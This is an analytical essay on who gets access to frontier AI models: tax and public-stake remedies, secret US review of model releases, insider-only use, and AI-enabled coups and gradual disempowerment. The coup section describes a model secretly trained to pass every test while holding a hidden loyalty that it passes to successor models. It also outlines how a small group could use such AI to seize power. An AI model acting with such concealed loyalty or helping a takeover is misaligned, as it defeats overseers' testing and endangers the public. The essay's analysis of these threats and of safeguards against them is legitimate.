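Albrecht objects that such a tax can hurt workers while they still earn wages. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 50% tax means that every machine has to earn 8% before tax. Companies then buy fewer machines, so each worker has less equipment and wages fall. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because savers can still spend their money instead of investing it. The objection is strongest during the transition and mostly stops applying if wages become a small part of income. By then the economy might be so productive that, as Mowshowitz argues, a very small tax could support everyone comfortably.

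A consumption tax, which Albrecht and others mention as an alternative, would do less to discourage saving. But rich people who reinvest nearly everything would pay little of it, so it would limit differences in living standards more than in wealth. A tax on the use of AI models seems better targeted but may work only temporarily. Growiec and colleagues rank it last in the long run because they expect income to shift from AI software to hardware.

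Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. The investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes less than a year. Very rapid growth would therefore make international agreement on capital taxes more important, but also give each country a bigger reward for breaking it.

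More people would have access to good investments if companies could list their shares more easily, or if small savers could more easily pool money to invest in private companies. If Anthropic had listed in March 2025, ordinary investors could have shared in its most profitable 20 months. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would gain nothing without help.

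Wider access to models is the only one of these remedies that directly removes an early user's head start, and it could be combined with any of the others. Selling the same model to every manufacturer on the same day would pass the savings on pumps to customers almost at once. It would also bring the AI company more revenue, so a government that wanted to limit the gains of both early users and AI companies would have to combine wider access with a tax or a public stake.

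The price of a public stake depends on when a government buys it. One per cent of Anthropic cost about $615 million in March 2025 and about $11 billion at the offer price. A government that had bought early would have made a very large gain, but it would have risked choosing one of the companies that have since fallen behind. Buying small stakes in every leading developer would reduce that risk, and so would taking shares instead of cash when companies need public land, power or loans.

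## How restricted access shifts political power

Deciding who may use the best AI models is a form of power, because a strong model can help its users campaign, investigate, sue, spy and govern. A public stake in an AI company would give people part of its profits but no say in that decision. Restricted access could concentrate power in three ways: officials could choose who benefits, a company or state could use systems that its critics cannot examine, and rulers could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation they have needed until now.

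### Choosing who gets a model first

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress imagines two ways the US government could abuse its review of new AI models. Before an election, officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and refuse the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one his family had invested in. No evidence has emerged that officials have done either.

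The value of favouring one political party with early access would depend on the timing. The first approved customers for GPT-5.6 had the model for 13 days before everyone else. A party with that lead in June would gain little by the November election, but with the same lead in late October it could test thousands of advertisements before its opponent had time to respond.

Officials have chosen who gets early access, but outsiders can't check how they chose. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the review framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government agreed to a narrower request that month but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

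The refusal still revealed information because the government had to describe the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 60 pages. Twenty-eight of the 30 records are messages to AI companies identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials sent them between 25 June and 17 September, so they were clearing partners for at least 12 weeks. The other two are the seven-page framework and a draft executive order from May. The government cited that draft, which predates the signed order, as its record on the legal authority for the framework.

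The government also said that the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Officials therefore seem to have chosen among organisations that a company already wanted to serve, which makes Conner's first abuse slightly harder. But if both parties were customers of the same company, officials could still clear one and not the other.

The administration cites four grounds for withholding the records: the risk of "grave damage to national security", commercial confidentiality, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and legal privileges that cover presidential communications, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice. The security argument is reasonable for some partners' names, since a thief who knows which small utility has a powerful hacking model knows where to steal access. It is weaker for the framework itself, which officials have already discussed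 with several companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order does not classify the framework. Officials could also publish how many partners they have approved and refused in each industry without naming any.

Smaller laboratories complain that large companies saw the rules first. Consulting large companies is natural because they build most of the models the rules would cover, but keeping the rules from everyone else afterwards is much harder to justify. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that reportedly determine which models it covers. Companies that met officials could at least ask what these terms meant.

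The White House AI framework could help or hurt developers of open-weight models. Their models appear to be outside the framework, which would spare them a review, but customers might prefer a rival's "government-approved" model. Groups including the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen are demanding that the framework be published. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports their concern that secrecy could entrench the most powerful laboratories.

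There is better evidence that the administration has punished a company than that it has favoured one. Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon is the clearest example. That case concerned defence work, and Conner accepts that the separate restriction on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But when officials apply unpublished criteria to a company they have already punished, outsiders can't tell whether they acted for safety or political reasons.

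### Systems that critics cannot examine

Officials can give favoured people access to a model only if they know it exists and its developer is willing to share it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, worries about a model that almost nobody outside the company knows exists. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

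He estimates that the public typically learns of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects leaders of an AGI project to try to keep it secret longer because they fear a public backlash, faster competition or an order to stop. Meanwhile, they would use the system to build stronger ones. A few dozen people would have to judge whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

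Kokotajlo thinks the project's leaders would tell the White House even if their motives were bad, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew would probably treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that the group wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe. If the system does work as intended, the same few people could use it to take over the government, or just to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions.

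He once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race between developers. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and China's government to learn about secret work through spying. He cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from most of Congress but failed to hide it from Stalin.

His remedy leaves the weights private. Companies would publish the test scores of their best internal models and a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public. Employees could publicly criticise the safety case without needing permission. Each company would give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it used internally.

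With so many users, some access would almost certainly leak. If each researcher had a 0.05% chance of letting someone else use their account, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. A company can close a leaked account, so leaks may be acceptable for a model that is dangerous only after long use. They are a much greater problem if one answer could help someone make a biological weapon.

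Another objection, from a reader who replied to Kokotajlo, is that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent system will hold the power, and publicity might only move the choice of goals from the company to the president. Kokotajlo admits that the same small group would still make the decisions under his plan, but he hopes that better-informed criticism would improve those decisions and make a secret seizure of power harder.

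### Why withholding a model need not slow its effects

A model can change the world without any outside users, because its developer can use it to write software, make scientific discoveries or build a better model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff were using both models "heavily" for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release Model 2 and described it as one of many exploratory versions.

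Anthropic disclosed more than Kokotajlo expected by default. But the company was less confident than before in its assessment of the risks, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements. Independent researchers would be especially useful in that situation.

*Model access for third-parties* (2026) proposes giving selected outsiders, such as safety researchers, auditors and people building defences, the same models as a laboratory's own staff. The general public would not get this access. The essay gives several reasons why outsiders have less access than staff now. A company may release its best model late or never, add safeguards that block legitimate research, charge more than researchers can pay, or reserve the tools for adapting the model to a particular task.

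A constant delay can become a much larger disadvantage if AI speeds up AI research. The essay uses one forecast of how many times faster software research would go with AI than without it:

| Date in the forecast | Insiders with the newest model | Outsiders three months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | 1.4 to 1 |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 to 1 |
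| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 to 1 |

The delay is three months in every row, but insiders go from being slightly faster than outsiders to 20 times as fast. If progress were steady, the ratio would stay about the same. The table's figures are speculative and, according to the essay, probably exaggerate the gap, since outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than programming.

The essay also described it as plausible, though unlikely, that Mythos-class models would be the last anyone could buy. Anthropic and OpenAI have since sold stronger ones, but researchers' access remains uneven. In the discussion of the essay, one participant noted that OpenAI had given METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, a version of GPT-5.6 without safeguards. Another reported that Apollo Research, which does similar work, had no version of Fable 5 without the filters on AI research. Some also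 suspected that such access now required government approval. If so, officials would be helping to choose who can check a company's claims.

The gap could become permanent if companies reserve their future frontier models for internal use, an option under debate at Anthropic and OpenAI in November, according to Mills. Outsiders might still get products based on these models for business, science or mathematics. People would experience the effects, such as new medicines or lost jobs, without being able to question the system behind them. The companies would also decide which industries changed first.

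Anthropic's ownership shows how few people could control such decisions. The company's share-sale filing created five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven founders owned about an eighth of the company when it went public, but they have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. They hold this majority through one special share owned by a company called Founder LLC (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

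A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. It could restrain the founders, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust would take over once enough founders had left. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the arrangement could protect research from investors who want quick profits. It could also let the founders delay an unsafe model at great cost to shareholders, or keep a safe one for the company's own use. The public knows who the seven founders are but has no vote in either case.

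### When rulers no longer need people's cooperation

People have often stopped seizures of power by refusing to take part. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of government. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. Their argument has four premises:

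1. Anyone who seizes power today needs many other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.
2. AI will become able to do much of the work of soldiers, officials and other workers.
3. A small group could make these systems loyal to itself, or have sole use of the most powerful ones.
4. Existing checks on power will not adapt in time.

The loyalty could be open or secret. A head of state might order that military AI systems obey him. A few people who controlled a model's training could secretly make it behave normally in every test and help them only when it had a real opportunity. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass on its hidden loyalty, and the armed forces might later buy one of those successors without knowing about the loyalty.

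Sole use of a powerful model would help a small group even if the model had no hidden loyalties. The group would have the equivalent of thousands of excellent strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone who might resist would have much weaker help.

Withholding a model from the public makes such a monopoly more likely and leaves fewer outsiders who could discover a secret loyalty. Withholding it matters much less when the loyalty is open. A president with an army of obedient drones could use it against citizens even if every citizen had an equally capable chatbot.

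The second premise is the furthest from being true, because armies still need people to repair vehicles, move supplies and hold territory. But a ruler may not need to replace all of these people. AI that reads every citizen's messages could find organisers before a strike begins, and software could do the work of civil servants who refuse an order.

Sole use might also be too brief to matter, since open-weight models are only months behind the public frontier. But if the speeds in the forecast for 2029 were roughly right, a few months might be enough. The argument that an AI company could stage a coup therefore depends heavily on very rapid progress, much more than the same argument about a head of state, who already controls an army and a police force.

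Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for companies and governments. Companies should train models to refuse to help anyone, including the company's own executives, seize power illegally. They should let independent teams search for secret loyalties, stop insiders from altering a model unnoticed, and share its abilities with several separate groups. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. They should also avoid merging all frontier development into one project, a merger Aschenbrenner expected the United States to carry out.

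### The case for a few accountable holders

Wide access also gives power to people who would abuse it. A model that helps a journalist search leaked records can also help a blackmailer, and a dictatorship could use it to track dissidents. Once GLM-5.3 was free to download, nobody could take it away from criminals or hostile states. A major attack might then concentrate power, because frightened voters and legislators may give a government emergency powers they would otherwise refuse.

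A small number of AGI holders would also be easier to inspect. A regulator could station staff at five companies, read their logs and question their executives, but it could not watch millions of people running models on their own computers. If a holder misused its model, investigators would know where to look for evidence and a court would know whom to punish.

This argument depends on the holders being accountable. Five companies are easier to oversee than five million users only if the overseer can see what they do and is independent enough to stop them. A government that relies on those companies for its own hacking tools may not be independent enough. If it also chooses their customers in secret, it needs oversight too.

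There are also options between giving everyone the weights and giving a model to one small group. Kokotajlo would keep the weights from terrorists while letting thousands of researchers use the model, and Davidson and colleagues would share abilities among several groups that can check one another. Both plans keep most of the protection against crime, as long as monitoring works.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

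Even if everyone had access to the same AI, people could gradually lose control of their institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

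Political power can shift without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A company replaces staff because AI costs less, and its competitors have to do the same or go out of business. Officials let AI draft rules because it works faster, until nobody in the office can write or check them without it. Each decision may be sensible, and some may be popular.

People could lose political influence if AI did most of the work, because strikes would do less damage. If people do 90% of the work in an economy, a complete strike cuts output by about 90%, and the government has to negotiate. If AI does 90% and keeps running, the same strike cuts output by about 10%, and the government can wait. Workers would still have the legal right to strike, but it would give them much less leverage. Changes in tax revenue could also weaken citizens' influence, because a state that gets its money from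 data centres has less need to keep its citizens productive or content.

Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to regain it in another. For example, people would normally vote for protection against economic change, but companies that earn most of the income can pay for lobbying, and AI systems may write much of what voters read.

Pensioners show that people can keep their formal rights even when the economy no longer depends on their work. They do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies protect their incomes carefully because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who can still strike. Nobody knows whether voting rights would be as secure if almost everyone depended on machines that a few people owned.

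General release does little to prevent this gradual loss of influence and could speed it up by letting more companies replace staff with AI. Restricting access might slow the loss outside the companies that have the model, but those companies and their approved partners would become more powerful in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues instead propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in important decisions and strengthening democratic institutions.

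### Safeguards on a restriction

If a government restricts a model, several rules could make favouritism harder. The table applies four of them to Conner's example of a party that gets early access.

| Safeguard | What it would do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Let the excluded party show that officials had ignored their own rules | Criteria so vague that any decision fits them |
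| Time limits | End the favoured party's lead on a known date | An election before that date, or repeated extensions |
| Judicial review | Let a judge order equal treatment | A favour that the excluded party never discovers |
| Access for legislatures, courts and opponents | Let the excluded party use or test the same model | A model that nobody has disclosed |

Published criteria would have the smallest downside, because officials could keep dangerous details in a secret annex. They would also make judicial review more effective, since judges need a standard to measure a decision against. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction, whatever law the government uses, and to consider giving itself the power to override restrictions. These requirements would close the gap in export law, which exempts such decisions from the usual grounds for challenge.

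National security need not prevent review, since federal judges can already inspect secret documents in private and could do so with the 30 withheld records. Delay is a bigger problem, because a ruling after an election can't restore a fair campaign. Even a 30-day time limit would be too long if the election were three weeks away. For political organisations, a simple rule of equal treatment would work better. Officials would have to approve both major parties for early access or neither, with a neutral way for smaller parties to qualify.

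A government can also keep secrets while letting its political opponents oversee it. American presidents can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress, four from each party. Since 1952 they have usually offered intelligence briefings to the other party's presidential candidate. A similar group could see which organisations have a restricted model, and its staff could test the model themselves instead of relying on the company or the White House. But candidates' briefings are a custom that a president can abandon, so opponents' access to AI would be more secure as a legal right. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

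These rules apply to internal use only if they also cover models that a company doesn't plan to release. The secret framework may partly do this. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that companies would keep a model in a secure environment while it is under review and log everyone who used it, and Nolan adds that their employees' access would be limited. But those limits would reportedly last up to 30 days and apply only to models that a company volunteers. A law could require the same logs for as long as anyone uses a frontier model, and let independent inspectors read them. The inspectors could then see whether an executive was using the company's best model to run a political campaign, or an official was using it to watch opponents.
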